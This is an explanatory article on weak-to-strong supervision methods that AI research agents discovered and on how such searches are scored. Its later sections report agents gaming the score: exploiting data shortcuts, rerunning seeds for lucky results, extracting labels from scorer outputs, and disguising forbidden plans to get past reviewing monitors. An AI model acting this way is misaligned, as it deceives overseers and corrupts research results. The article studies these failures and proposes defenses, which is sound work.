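This suggests that a team's general behaviour is fairly repeatable, which makes the April result look less like an accident. However, *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* compares the agents' behaviour and gives no scores for the repeats. Chen and colleagues also found that scores can vary a good deal. Running three teams with directions and three without would cost about $108,000 at the April price and give a first estimate of how much the final PGR varies from team to team.

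## The methods the agents found and the signals they use

Without gold labels, a weak-to-strong method needs other evidence about which weak labels are right. The agents in Anthropic's search took most of that evidence from the strong student, using its guesses before training, its internal activations and how quickly it learned particular examples.

A second source of guesses helps because a label is more likely to be right when both sources agree on it. Suppose the weak supervisor picks the better of two replies 65% of the time, the untrained strong model does so 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 56% of pairs, and the weak label is right on 81% of those. Where they disagree, the weak label is right only 44% of the time. Training mainly on the pairs where they agree gives the student much more accurate labels, even though nobody has checked them.

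This gain depends on the mistakes being independent. If the supervisor also mislabels every pair that the strong model gets wrong, the two agree on 95% of pairs and the weak label is right on 68% of those, barely better than before. Both models in the testbed are Qwen models, so they may well share some mistakes, such as preferring long replies.

Wen and colleagues published pseudocode for five of the agents' methods, which had PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93 on the chat data. They do not say which method reached 0.97, the best score they report for the agents.

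### A consistency probe with gradient-free refinement (PGR 0.93)

The highest-scoring of the five starts from contrast-consistent search (CCS), a technique for reading a model's knowledge from its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, developed it for yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" They write each question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activations for both versions. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the answer word itself no longer separates the two groups. Then they train a probe, a very small classifier, to turn each activation into a probability that the statement is true. If the probe gives p⁺ to the "Yes"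 version and p⁻ to the "No" version, its loss on that question is

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one version is true. The other term penalises indecision, since a probe that gave 0.5 to everything would otherwise have zero loss. A probe that gives 0.9 to the true version and 0.1 to the false one has a loss of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a probe that always gives 0.5.

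CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for prompting the same models with their answers balanced between the two options, and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. When Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to mislead one model by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions, its prompted accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

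The loss does not distinguish truth from falsehood. A probe that gives 0.1 to every true statement and 0.9 to every false one also has a loss of 0.01. Burns, Ye and colleagues reported whichever reading of the probe was more accurate, which uses a little information from the gold labels. The agents chose the reading that agreed with most of the weak labels. With the accuracies assumed above, the correct reading would agree with about 560 of 1,000 weak labels, nearly four standard errors above half, so even a poor supervisor can reliably identify it.

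The agents' method then has five steps:

1. It shows the strong model each pair of replies in both orders, trains a CCS probe on every layer, and keeps the layer with the lowest loss.
2. It compares the probe's verdict with the weak label. If they agree, the example gets a weight equal to the higher of the two confidences. If they disagree, it gets a small fraction of the lower one.
3. It samples training examples according to these weights and fine-tunes the student for one pass on their weak labels, with both orders of each pair.
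4. It refines the student by trial and error, without any labels.
5. It repeats all of this with 16 seeds, averages each student's verdicts over the two orders, discards the most extreme 15% of the students' predictions at each end, and averages the rest.

During the refinement, the agents' method adjusts only one of the two thin matrices in each part of a LoRA adapter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's original weights and, for each large weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and a rank of 8, this means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

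It does so with an evolution strategy, which improves a model by making random changes to its weights and moving towards the changes that score well. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, apply random changes to many copies of a model, score every copy, and update the original by an average of the changes weighted by their scores. The agents' version tries one random change δ at a time, in both directions, and updates the weights θ by

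θ ← θ + α × (score of θ + δ − score of θ − δ) / 2σ × δ

where α is the step size and σ the typical size of the random change. The score comes from 200 unlabelled training pairs:

score = average of [1 − |p − (1 − p′)|] × |2p − 1|

The student's probability that the first reply is better is p, and p′ is the probability it gives the new first reply after the two are swapped. If p is 0.9 and p′ is 0.2, the score for that pair is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A student that gives 0.9 to whichever reply comes first scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the refinement penalizes this position bias.

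The consistency score does not remove a length bias. A student that always chose the longer reply with complete confidence would get a perfect score of 1, because swapping the order of the replies doesn't change which one is longer. Only the earlier training on weak labels directs the student toward the intended task. The chat test data include long replies that are wrong, so a student that had learned to favour length would probably not have reached 0.93. On another dataset, though, the consistency score could reward the wrong rule.

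The method may not need an evolution strategy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses one for an objective that compares a model's answers to two separate prompts, on the grounds that ordinary training treats each prompt as a separate example. The agents' score also compares two prompts, but it is a simple function of two probabilities, and CCS trains its probe by gradient descent on a similar comparison. Evolution strategies may have another advantage, since Qiu and colleagues found them less prone than reinforcement learning to exploiting a flawed reward. They attribute this to optimizing the average score of many models with slightly different weights. Averaging might help against tricks that fail when the weights change slightly, but preferring long replies would still work.

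The order of the steps also has a precedent. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes earlier work that trained LoRA adapters on labelled examples and then refined a small set of their parameters with an evolution strategy. The unlabelled swap score and the use of CCS to filter weak labels appear to be new. Part of the 0.93 may come from averaging 16 students, which the server does not do for the ceiling.

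### A posterior for each label (PGR 0.78)

The posterior method replaces each weak label with a probability that combines the label with the strong model's own estimate. The untrained strong model first compares each pair of replies under three prompt templates, in both orders. This gives six margins, each the log probability of answer A minus that of answer B, and the method turns them into a prior probability for A.

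The method then treats the weak label as the true answer after passing through a noisy channel, a line of communication that sometimes flips it. Suppose reply A is short and accurate, and reply B is longer and contains a factual error. The strong model's prior for A is 0.7 and the weak supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor picks the worse reply 20% of the time, Bayes' rule gives

P(A is better) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 = 0.37

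The label is still B, but with less certainty. If the supervisor is wrong 40% of the time, the result becomes 0.28 / 0.46 = 0.61 and the label changes to A.

| Error rate when A is better | Error rate when B is better | Posterior for A | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.37 | B |
| 30% | 30% | 0.50 | Tie |
| 40% | 40% | 0.61 | A |
| 50% | 50% | 0.70 | A |
| 45% | 10% | 0.54 | A |

At a 50% error rate the weak label carries no information, so the posterior equals the prior. The last row describes a supervisor that favours longer replies. Its average error rate is 27.5%, which would leave the label at B if it wrongly chose longer and shorter replies equally often. Because it mostly errs towards the longer reply, its vote for B is weaker evidence for B.

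The error rates in the agents' method vary from one example to the next, depending on the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins differ between prompts, and whether the margins point the same way as the weak label. The method estimates these rates without gold labels by choosing the values that make the observed weak labels most probable.

In a simplified case, the strong model gives A a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 pairs, and the supervisor chooses A on 66 of them. If the supervisor is equally accurate whichever reply is better, an accuracy of c should produce a share of 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c). Setting this equal to 0.66 gives c = 0.7, so the method would estimate that the supervisor is right 70% of the time. However, a supervisor with 90% accuracy would also choose A on 66 pairs if the strong model were overconfident and A were really better on only 70 of them.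 The weak labels alone cannot distinguish these cases, so an overconfident strong model can cause the method to underestimate a good supervisor's accuracy and overwrite correct labels.

If the strong model's priors were all 0.5, the supervisor would choose A half the time however accurate it was, and the method could learn nothing about the errors. Something similar seems to have happened on Claude Sonnet 4, where the method's gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to preference margins that were too weak to correct labels. In its announcement, Anthropic calls the method used in that trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the posterior method.

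Once the method has a posterior for every label, it applies expectation-maximization (EM), a procedure for fitting a model when some quantity is unobserved, in this case the true labels. EM alternates between estimating that quantity and refitting the model as though the estimates were correct. In each of two rounds, the agents train the student on the posteriors, re-estimate the error rates using the student's predictions, and recompute the posteriors. This can improve the labels if the trained student predicts them more accurately than the untrained model. It can also entrench early mistakes, because a student trained on the posteriors will tend to agree with them.

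The method most resembles those from weak supervision, an older field in which tools such as Snorkel combine several noisy sources of labels by estimating how reliable each one is. The agents had only one supervisor, so the method uses the strong model's answers to different prompts in place of the other sources. That substitution, with error rates that depend on the example, appears to be new.

The confidence term from the original weak-to-strong experiments is a cruder version of the same idea. It trains the student towards a mixture of the weak label and the student's own current choice, usually in equal parts. If the weak label gives A a probability of 0.3 and the student currently chooses A, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. The posterior method sets this balance separately for each example. A fixed balance may do little for models this small. The research group EleutherAI tested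 the confidence term with a half-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor and an eight-billion-parameter Llama student. It beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135).

### Overlap density (PGR 0.75)

The overlap method discards half of the training data. It converts each training example into an embedding, a list of numbers from one of the frozen strong model's layers, in which the model places similar texts close together. It then scores every example on four signals:

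- **Predictability.** A simple classifier learns to predict weak labels from embeddings on part of the data, and then predicts the labels of the rest. An example scores well if the classifier expected its label.
- **Nearest-neighbour smoothness.** This is the share of an example's closest neighbours that have the same weak label. If 17 of its 20 neighbours do, the share is 0.85.
- **Density.** An example scores well if its neighbours are close to it, so that it is not an outlier.
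- **Medium confidence.** The best score goes to weak labels with a probability of about 0.89 for one answer. The agents' pseudocode treats near-certainty as a sign of a shortcut and uncertainty as a sign of noise.

The method rescales the signals, adds them with different weights, keeps the top half of the examples in each class, and trains the student on the weak labels of those examples.

The name comes from Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. They argue that a student learns most from examples containing both an easy pattern, which the supervisor can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. For instance, the worse reply in a pair might be both too short and factually wrong. The supervisor labels the pair correctly because that reply is too short, and the student can learn from the label that factual errors are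 bad. The student can then judge a pair in which the worse reply's only flaw is a factual error, which the supervisor would label almost at random. Using a half-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor and an eight-billion-parameter Llama student, they found that students generally improved as the share of these overlapping examples in the training data rose.

The original method for finding such examples first sets aside examples on which the supervisor has low confidence, because these probably contain only the hard pattern. It then searches the rest for examples whose embeddings resemble the ones set aside. The agents' method doesn't make this comparison. It resembles the original only in preferring examples with medium confidence, which avoids both very easy and very hard ones.

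Wen and colleagues give overlap density as an example of an idea they found "alien", but most of its parts have precedents. EleutherAI trained nearest-neighbour and logistic classifiers on the student's activations, removed the 10% of examples whose weak labels disagreed most with the classifier, and trained the student on the rest. This usually did worse than plain training. The agents' version removes 50%, scores each example with a classifier that was not trained on it, and adds two more signals. Any of these changes could explain the better result. EleutherAI also used different datasets and a different student.

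Lang and colleagues use neighbours in a related way. A classifier first predicts whether the strong model knows the answer to a question, and if so, the student trains on the strong model's own answer. For the other questions, the new label is 90% the weak label and 10% a weighted average of the labels on nearby questions. On a dataset of commonsense reading questions, with a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor, this raised PGR from 21% for plain training to 45%. PGR was 38% without the neighbour averaging and 21% without the classifier, so most of the benefit came from using the strong model's answers. Lang and colleagues train the classifier on gold labels from other datasets, which none of the agents' five methods needs.

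These neighbour methods all assume that similar examples have the same correct label. They can correct isolated mistakes, but a supervisor that consistently prefers long replies may give a whole neighbourhood the same wrong label. The methods would keep those labels because they agree with one another and are predictable. The agents could also adjust the signal weights, the 50% cut and the ideal confidence level against the hidden score. On a task without gold labels, a user would have to guess these settings.

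### Confident labels first (PGR 0.68)

The two-phase curriculum is the simplest of the five. It first trains the student for two passes on the half of the data where the supervisor is most confident, then for three more passes on all of the data at half the learning rate. If each pass is weighted by its learning rate, the confident examples get the equivalent of 3.5 passes at the initial rate and the rest get 1.5.

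The agents justified the method by the minimum description length principle, which favours the explanation that gives the shortest description of the data. In their reading, a model can compress the supervisor's confident labels, and the other labels contain more noise. In practice, the method uses only the supervisor's own confidence to decide which labels to believe. The strong model contributes what it already knows about the task, and training it on cleaner labels first may draw out this knowledge before it begins to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

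This assumption conflicts with one behind the overlap method. A label with 99% confidence goes into the first phase of the curriculum, but the overlap method penalises it as a likely shortcut. Both methods scored well on the same data, so high confidence can't be a reliable sign of either correctness or error there.

One of the human-tuned baselines also trains on confident weak labels, and none of those baselines had a PGR above 0.23 on the chat data. EPFL's *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* selects or reweights preference data by a weak model's confidence, and reports that a confident subset gives substantially better results. The curriculum differs by returning to the rest of the data afterwards, at a lower learning rate. It would be surprising if so small a change accounted for most of the increase from 0.23 to 0.68, and the agents' much longer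 tuning may explain part of it.

### Smoothing the labels that the student cannot learn (PGR 0.62)

The last method uses the student's progress during training as evidence about the labels. It splits the training data in two, trains a copy of the strong model on the weak labels of each half, and has each copy label the half it did not train on. The new labels cannot repeat the original errors from memory, because each copy labels only examples whose weak labels it never saw.

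The method then trains another copy on the new labels and records how much the loss on each example falls between the first time the model sees it and the last. It ranks the examples by this drop. The top 60% keep their labels, and those in the bottom 40% move towards 0.5:

new label = (1 − ε) × label + ε × 0.5

The value of ε rises from 0 at the 40th percentile to 1 at the bottom, with most of the increase near the bottom. If it follows a squared curve, as the pseudocode suggests, a label of 0.9 becomes 0.8 at the 20th percentile and 0.59 at the 5th. A fresh student then trains on all the examples.

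The agents called the drop in loss "epiplexity", a term from Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026). *From Entropy to Epiplexity* defines it as the amount of structure that a model with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. The area between the loss curve and its final level gives a rough estimate. Epiplexity is low for very repetitive data, because there is little to learn, and for random data, because nothing in it is predictable.

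This causes a problem when the agents' method applies the idea to single examples. Suppose the loss falls from 0.70 to 0.15 on one example, from 0.70 to 0.68 on a second, and from 0.15 to 0.10 on a third. The student has learned something from the first and almost nothing from the second, whose label may well be noise. It already had the third nearly right, but the small drop makes that example look like noise too, so the method may weaken a correct label. The loss can also fall because the model has memorized a wrong label. Finzi and colleagues warn that their measure does not distinguish structure that matters for a particular task from structure that does not. A consistent preference for long replies is structure in this sense, and the student could learn it quickly.

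EleutherAI also tried using a trained student to improve its own training labels and then training a fresh copy on them, but two rounds of this did not reliably help. The agents instead relabel examples with a model that was not trained on them, and use learning progress on each example (epiplexity) to decide which labels to soften. This use of epiplexity appears to be new.

### What has to hold in a new setting

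Each method depends on a relationship between its evidence and the correct answers, and this relationship might not hold for other data or models.

| Method | PGR on chat | What must hold | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe and evolution strategy | 0.93 | Swapping the two answers reverses the correct verdict, and correctness is more prominent in the activations than other features that survive swapping | The student becomes confident and consistent about the wrong feature |
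| Noisy-channel posterior | 0.78 | The strong model's zero-shot preferences are informative and not overconfident, and its mistakes differ from the supervisor's | Labels barely change, or correct labels get overwritten |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Similar examples have the same correct label, and the supervisor's mistakes are scattered among them | The method keeps clusters of consistent mistakes |
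| Confident-first curriculum | 0.68 | The supervisor's confidence tracks its correctness | The student learns the supervisor's most confident mistakes first |
| Smoothing by learnability | 0.62 | A larger drop in loss means that a label is more likely to be right | The method weakens easy correct labels and keeps regular mistakes |

Swap symmetry suits the chat data, where each example contains two replies. Math and coding verification have only one solution to judge, so a user of the first method would have to find a substitute for swapping, such as asking whether the solution is right and then whether it is wrong. Even then, the probe might find something other than correctness. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that CCS implicitly assumes that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after CCS removes the difference between the two answer words. Canavan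 and colleagues found cases where this assumption was false.

Relying on zero-shot preferences already caused problems within the testbed. One of the two methods that Wen and colleagues tried on other tasks relied heavily on these preferences. It worked on math but failed on coding, where the strong model's zero-shot predictions were much weaker.

An experimenter can check some of these assumptions without using the hidden answers. She can count how often the strong model reverses its verdict when the order of the replies is swapped, or check whether most of its preference margins are near zero. The weak supervisor's training half comes with gold labels, so she can hold out part of it and measure whether the supervisor's confident answers are right more often than its less confident ones. The result applies to the student's data only if the two halves are similar, and on harder tasks the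 supervisor's confidence may be a much poorer guide to whether its answers are right.

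## High scores that do not come from better supervision

The agents in Anthropic's April search sometimes raised PGR without making better use of a weak supervisor. Some found patterns in the data that gave away the labels, some repeated a training run until it got a lucky score, and some worked out labels from the server's responses. Wen and colleagues had tried hard to make the testbed resistant to tricks, but they predicted none of these, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. An experimenter needs more than the score to distinguish these tricks from real progress.

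### Shortcuts in the data

In the math data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. Suppose ten solutions end in 204 five times, in 102 twice, and in three other numbers once each. Labelling the five that end in 204 "correct" and the rest "incorrect" takes no mathematical ability. This tends to work because correct reasoning always leads to the same number, while mistakes lead to different ones. According to Anthropic, the agent skipped the weak supervisor and told the strong model to choose the most common answer.

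Voting among several attempts is a legitimate way to improve a model's answers, and someone overseeing a real system could do it too. It is a shortcut here because the experiment is meant to measure whether weak labels can draw out the strong model's ability to judge a solution, and voting uses neither the labels nor that ability. It also fails when most attempts make the same mistake, which is when a supervisor most needs help.

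The solutions in the coding data came from several language models. The agents grouped them by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct programs. If one model's programs are correct 80% of the time and another's 30%, and each wrote half the data, labelling all of the first model's programs correct and all of the second's incorrect gives 75% accuracy. An agent might not need gold labels to do this, because averaging weak labels over a large group could show which model wrote more correct programs.

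Agents also wrote and ran unit tests for the solutions, which can produce labels far more accurate than either model's. If the weak supervisor is 65% accurate and the ceiling is 75%, labels that are 95% accurate would have a PGR of 3. A score well above 1 is therefore a reason to inspect the method when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is reasonably large. Running code is a good way to review it, but it doesn't show how to supervise work that no test can check.

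Wen and colleagues report that high-scoring methods based on patterns in the math and coding data also did well on the out-of-distribution splits, which used problems from a different competition and harder programming tasks. These shortcuts depended on how the researchers had collected and labelled solutions written by models. If they built the out-of-distribution splits in the same way, as seems likely, correct solutions to the new math problems would still agree with each other, a better programmer would still write more correct programs, and unit tests would still work on harder tasks.

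A new split can therefore expose a shortcut only if it changes the feature the shortcut uses. Keeping one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, as Canavan and colleagues did with their own math data, would stop an agent from picking the most frequent answer, but not from grouping solutions by author. An experimenter can't deliberately remove a pattern she hasn't noticed, which is one reason to also test on whole datasets that other people built for other purposes.

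### Keeping the luckiest of many scores

Suppose agents try 150 methods that all have a true PGR of 0.20, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. On average, the largest of 150 such errors is about 2.6 standard deviations, so the highest measured PGR will be about 0.46. The method with that score is no better than the others, even if every agent reported its scores honestly.

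| Methods tried | Expected best score, if every true PGR is 0.20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.42 |
| 150 | 0.46 |
| 400 | 0.50 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few dozen attempts. The inflation is smaller when the errors are correlated, as they usually are for methods scored on the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two errors, the best of 150 attempts would appear to have a PGR of about 0.39.

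In real searches, some methods are also better than others. Suppose the true PGRs vary around 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the errors are independent and the same size as before. The best score will be about 0.57, but the true PGR of the method that achieved it will be about 0.39. About half of its apparent lead over the average method is real, and the other half can be expected to disappear when the method is tested again.

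A rough calculation suggests the size of this bias in the August study by Chen and colleagues, where each reported method was the best of roughly 150. A typical search used four benchmarks with about 200 test examples each. If the untrained model behaved well on half of the examples, the error on the combined score would be about 0.035, and the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 0.09 better than it was. On sycophancy, the agents' best method closed 23% of the gap to a perfect score, so luck could account for a noticeable share of that gain but probably not all.

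Agents can also exploit luck deliberately. In the most extreme case in April, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. A lucky seed may produce a model that merely happens to get these particular questions right, or one that really is slightly better and would keep its lead on new questions. Even in the second case, the lead isn't evidence of a better method, because anyone who reran the method would draw new seeds and lose the advantage.

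Training each generation on the last winner makes the problem worse. Each choice of winner depends on the gold labels, so the process gradually trains models on information the supervisor is not supposed to have. For the same reason, Burns and colleagues did not count early stopping on gold labels as a method.

Wen and colleagues describe the kinds of cheating they saw in April but do not count them, while Chen and colleagues do give a count. After each run, one model split the full record of an agent's work, including its reasoning, into chunks and rated each chunk from 1 to 5 for suspicious behaviour. If any chunk scored 4 or more, Claude Opus 4.8 read the whole record to confirm whether the agent had cheated or tried to.

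They confirmed cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. The categories overlap:

- In 26 cases, the agent simply reran the same model and hoped for a higher score. One described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In 10 cases, it created training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor that approved its code.
- In 8 cases, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed proposals.

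Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its search. It was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, and the researchers did not report it as their result for any of the ten failures.

These figures are reassuring about that study, but they are probably a lower bound. The monitor could only catch cheating visible in the records, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to evade detection. The agents also submitted trained models and never saw the test examples, which removed some of the opportunities to cheat that were available in April. The 2.4% also excludes the bias from choosing the best of 150 honest attempts, which affects every method they report.

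### Labels that leak through the scorer

An agent can work out individual labels from precise scores on repeated submissions, as some of the April agents found. A few labels make little difference to PGR, but an agent with unlimited submissions can keep collecting them.

The experimenter can find out what caused a high score by rerunning the agent's code herself, without access to the scoring server, and then changing the test data. The table shows the results she should expect.

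| Cause of the high score | New seeds, same test set | Fresh questions built in the same way | Dataset built in a different way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Stays high | Stays high | Usually falls |
| Lucky seed | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Lucky fit to the test questions | Stays fairly high | Falls | Falls |
| Leaked labels | Falls, unless the code contains the labels | Falls | Falls |
| Better supervision | Stays high | Stays high | May stay high or fall |

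### Limiting what the scorer reveals

Statisticians studied this problem long before AI agents did research. A single finished model's score on hidden data is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. But if a researcher uses that score to design the next model, the next model depends on the hidden data, and its score on the same data is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to keep a guarantee by limiting how much an analyst learns from each answer about the hidden data.

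One of their arguments is based on how many bits the analyst has learned from the hidden data. If everything she has learned fits into k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories, each leading to one final model. The chance that the final model's score is badly wrong is then at most 2ᵏ times the chance for a single model chosen in advance. Combining this with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a limit on how far a model's test accuracy can exceed its true accuracy. The table gives this limit with 95% confidence, treating a score reported to two decimal places as one of 100 possible values.

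| What the agents receive during the search | 1,000 questions | 25,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 7.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Ten scores to two decimal places | 15.7 points | 3.1 points |
| 400 scores to two decimal places | 96 points | 19 points |

With 1,000 questions and a 10-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, even ten precise scores can allow an error larger than the gap. This is a worst case, in which the agent extracts as much as possible from every score, and an ordinary search would extract far less. But it shows that coarser scores and larger test sets protect against this error much better than moderate limits on the number of submissions.

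Dwork and colleagues also designed a *reusable holdout* called Thresholdout, which uses an open dataset and a hidden one. When the analyst proposes a model, the program compares the model's average scores on the two. If the scores are close, the program reports only that they are, which reveals a single bit. If they differ, the model has overfitted the open data, and the program returns an estimate with random noise added. The number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden dataset, provided that the number of overfitted models grows no faster than the square of that size.

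Thresholdout would need changes for a weak-to-strong search, because the agents have no gold labels and so no open score to compare with. The experimenter could split her labelled test data in two, let the server return ordinary scores on one half, and use the other half only to check whether those scores hold. Agents that pick seeds or collect labels would repeatedly overfit the first half and use up Thresholdout's allowance for overfitted models. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a simpler approach, in which a scientist forms hypotheses on one dataset by any adaptive method and confirms them on a protected dataset before publication.

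*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies a setting even closer to the April search. Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, gives competitors test questions without the labels and scores their predictions on a leaderboard. Blum and Hardt showed that a competitor could climb this leaderboard by submitting random guesses and combining those that scored well. In their simulation, 4,000 random labels determined the leaderboard and another 8,000 did not. The combined guesses appeared to do much better than chance on the leaderboard but scored about 50% on the other labels. This gap grows as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions that count toward the leaderboard.

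Their alternative, the Ladder, returns a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The worst-case error then grows only as (log k / n)^(1/3). Each new record is harder to beat, so k random guesses produce only about log k new records. Another version replaces the fixed margin with the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best.

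With a small test set, the Ladder would hide even sizable improvements from agents. Suppose two students are each about 70% accurate, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of 1,000 questions. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 1.4 points. If the gap in PGR's denominator is 10 points, the server would report only PGR improvements of about 0.14 or more. With 25,000 questions, that threshold would fall to about 0.03. The agents would also get no score for a method that did worse than the previous best, although they could still read its training logs.

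Rounding has a similar drawback. Blum and Hardt's attack works whenever the rounding error is smaller than 1/√n, with n questions. For 1,000 questions this is 3.2 points of accuracy, or 0.32 of PGR, so rounding to the nearest 0.05 would not rule out the attack. An experimenter would need 40,000 questions to report PGR in steps of 0.05 without falling below that threshold.

According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a competitor with several accounts weakens the Ladder, and the test data needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Nine agents that share their findings are effectively one competitor with nine accounts, so the server should keep a single best score for the whole team.

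None of these guarantees is strong at the scale of the April search. For 400 submissions and 1,000 questions, (log k / n)^(1/3) is about 0.18 before any constants, which is larger than the gap between supervisor and ceiling. The Ladder did much better than this in Blum and Hardt's simulations, with only a small bias under attack. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a real Kaggle competition and found that even the ordinary leaderboard had overfitted very little. They suggest that people who use a leaderboard only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are already doing roughly what the Ladder would force them to do.

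### A long search that kept improving

More recent evidence from AI agents suggests that an honest search overfits less than it could in the worst case. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes research agents that Meta tested on 30 past Kaggle competitions. In earlier systems, results on the final test had improved at first and then got worse as the search continued. Choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points. Researchers had mostly interpreted this as overfitting.

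Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that inconsistent scoring was the cause. Agents in the earlier systems scored their own solutions on data splits they chose, so an easy split or a bug in the scoring code could make a poor solution look excellent. The new system fixed the splits before the search began. Agents trained on 80% of the labelled data and received scores, but no labels, from a search set of another 10%. The system used the remaining 10% only to choose the final entry.

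The results below give the average share of human competitors that an entry would have beaten, with standard errors of 3.4 to 4.3 points.

| Scoring during the search | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and hidden | 71.8% | 76.0% |
| Calculated by the agents | 56.8% | 56.3% |

With fixed scoring, the results kept improving for three days. Choosing the final entry by its search score worked about as well as choosing it by its score on the selection set, which no agent had optimized. If the agents had been memorizing the search set, entries chosen by search score should have got worse over time. The entry chosen this way was about 4 points behind the best one, a gap Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute to noise in the scores. They add that overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

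This is good evidence that hundreds of hours of searching against a hidden score do not necessarily make the score unreliable. But the agents in Meta's experiment had labelled training data, so they could make progress by ordinary means. Weak-to-strong agents have no gold labels, so each leaked label is more useful to them. Meta's system also ran each agent's code itself, in a separate container, and returned one score. This makes adjusting individual answers much harder than on the April server, which accepted any list of predictions.

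The same system did worse on a second set of 20 tasks taken from research papers. It beat the best published result on 11 of them, but the researchers read the code and found problems with five of those results. On a set of financial questions, an agent downloaded the original dataset, built a table of the test answers and scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a published best of 0.78. On another task, the agents trained on data that turned out to be the benchmark's test set. The other three results relied on pretrained models that had probably already seen the test problems, or had been trained on nearly the same task. Hidden scoring could not prevent this, because the answers were available elsewhere.

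The proportion is also much higher than the 2.4% Chen and colleagues found, partly because Meta counted only record-breaking results, while they counted every method the agents proposed. A search keeps whatever scores highest, so a shortcut that occurs in a small share of attempts can easily account for a large share of the winners. Inspecting a random sample of methods would therefore underestimate the problem, and an experimenter with limited time should read the code of the highest-scoring methods first.

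### Whether to limit submissions

Wen and colleagues found that a limit on submissions suppressed the cheating only when it was set at around ten. They give no figures for the other limits they tried or for how much the cheating raised scores under each limit. Their claim is about whether the cheating appeared, but a limit can also reduce how much an agent gains from cheating, depending on the kind of cheating.

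Limiting submissions only partly reduces the inflation that comes from selecting on noise. In the example with a true PGR of 0.20, cutting 400 submissions to 50 reduces the inflation of the best score from 0.30 to 0.22, and with ten submissions it is still 0.15. A limit helps much more against leaked labels, because the number of labels an agent can extract is roughly proportional to its submissions. It makes no difference to shortcuts, because an agent that has labelled the test data by running the code needs only one submission.

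A very tight limit on submissions would also damage the search. Ten submissions among nine agents would give each about one, with almost no chance to revise an idea after seeing its score. A shared score that changes only after a clear improvement, measured on a much larger test set, would probably protect the result better and let the agents keep working.

The experimenter still needs a final test, and she should score only one method on it. If she scored five equally good finalists with a standard error of 0.13 and reported the best, the reported PGR would be about 0.15 too high on average. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using one benchmark to choose among the leading methods and then testing the winner in simulated conversations that had played no part in the choice. Fresh questions from the same source would remove the effects of luck and leaked labels, but the April shortcuts would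 probably have worked on them too.

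## Holding out datasets, task types and models when scoring a discovered method

Testing a method on new questions from the same source can't show whether it depends on one dataset, one kind of task or one pair of models, because those stay the same. To measure *transfer* (whether a method keeps its gain on datasets, task types or models that weren't used to find it), an experimenter has to hold back whole datasets and models. The table lists what to hold back, roughly from least to most demanding, for a method that agents found on chat preference data with small Qwen models.

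| What is new in the test | Example | What a good score makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Unused pairs of replies from the same chat dataset | A lucky fit to the old questions, or leaked labels |
| Dataset | Pairs of replies that another team collected and labelled | A shortcut in the way one team built its data |
| Task type | Math or coding verification | Dependence on something peculiar to chat data, such as having two replies to swap |
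| Model family | A Llama supervisor and student | Dependence on quirks of two particular networks |
| Larger model | A student with 32 billion parameters instead of 4 billion | Dependence on the limits of small students |

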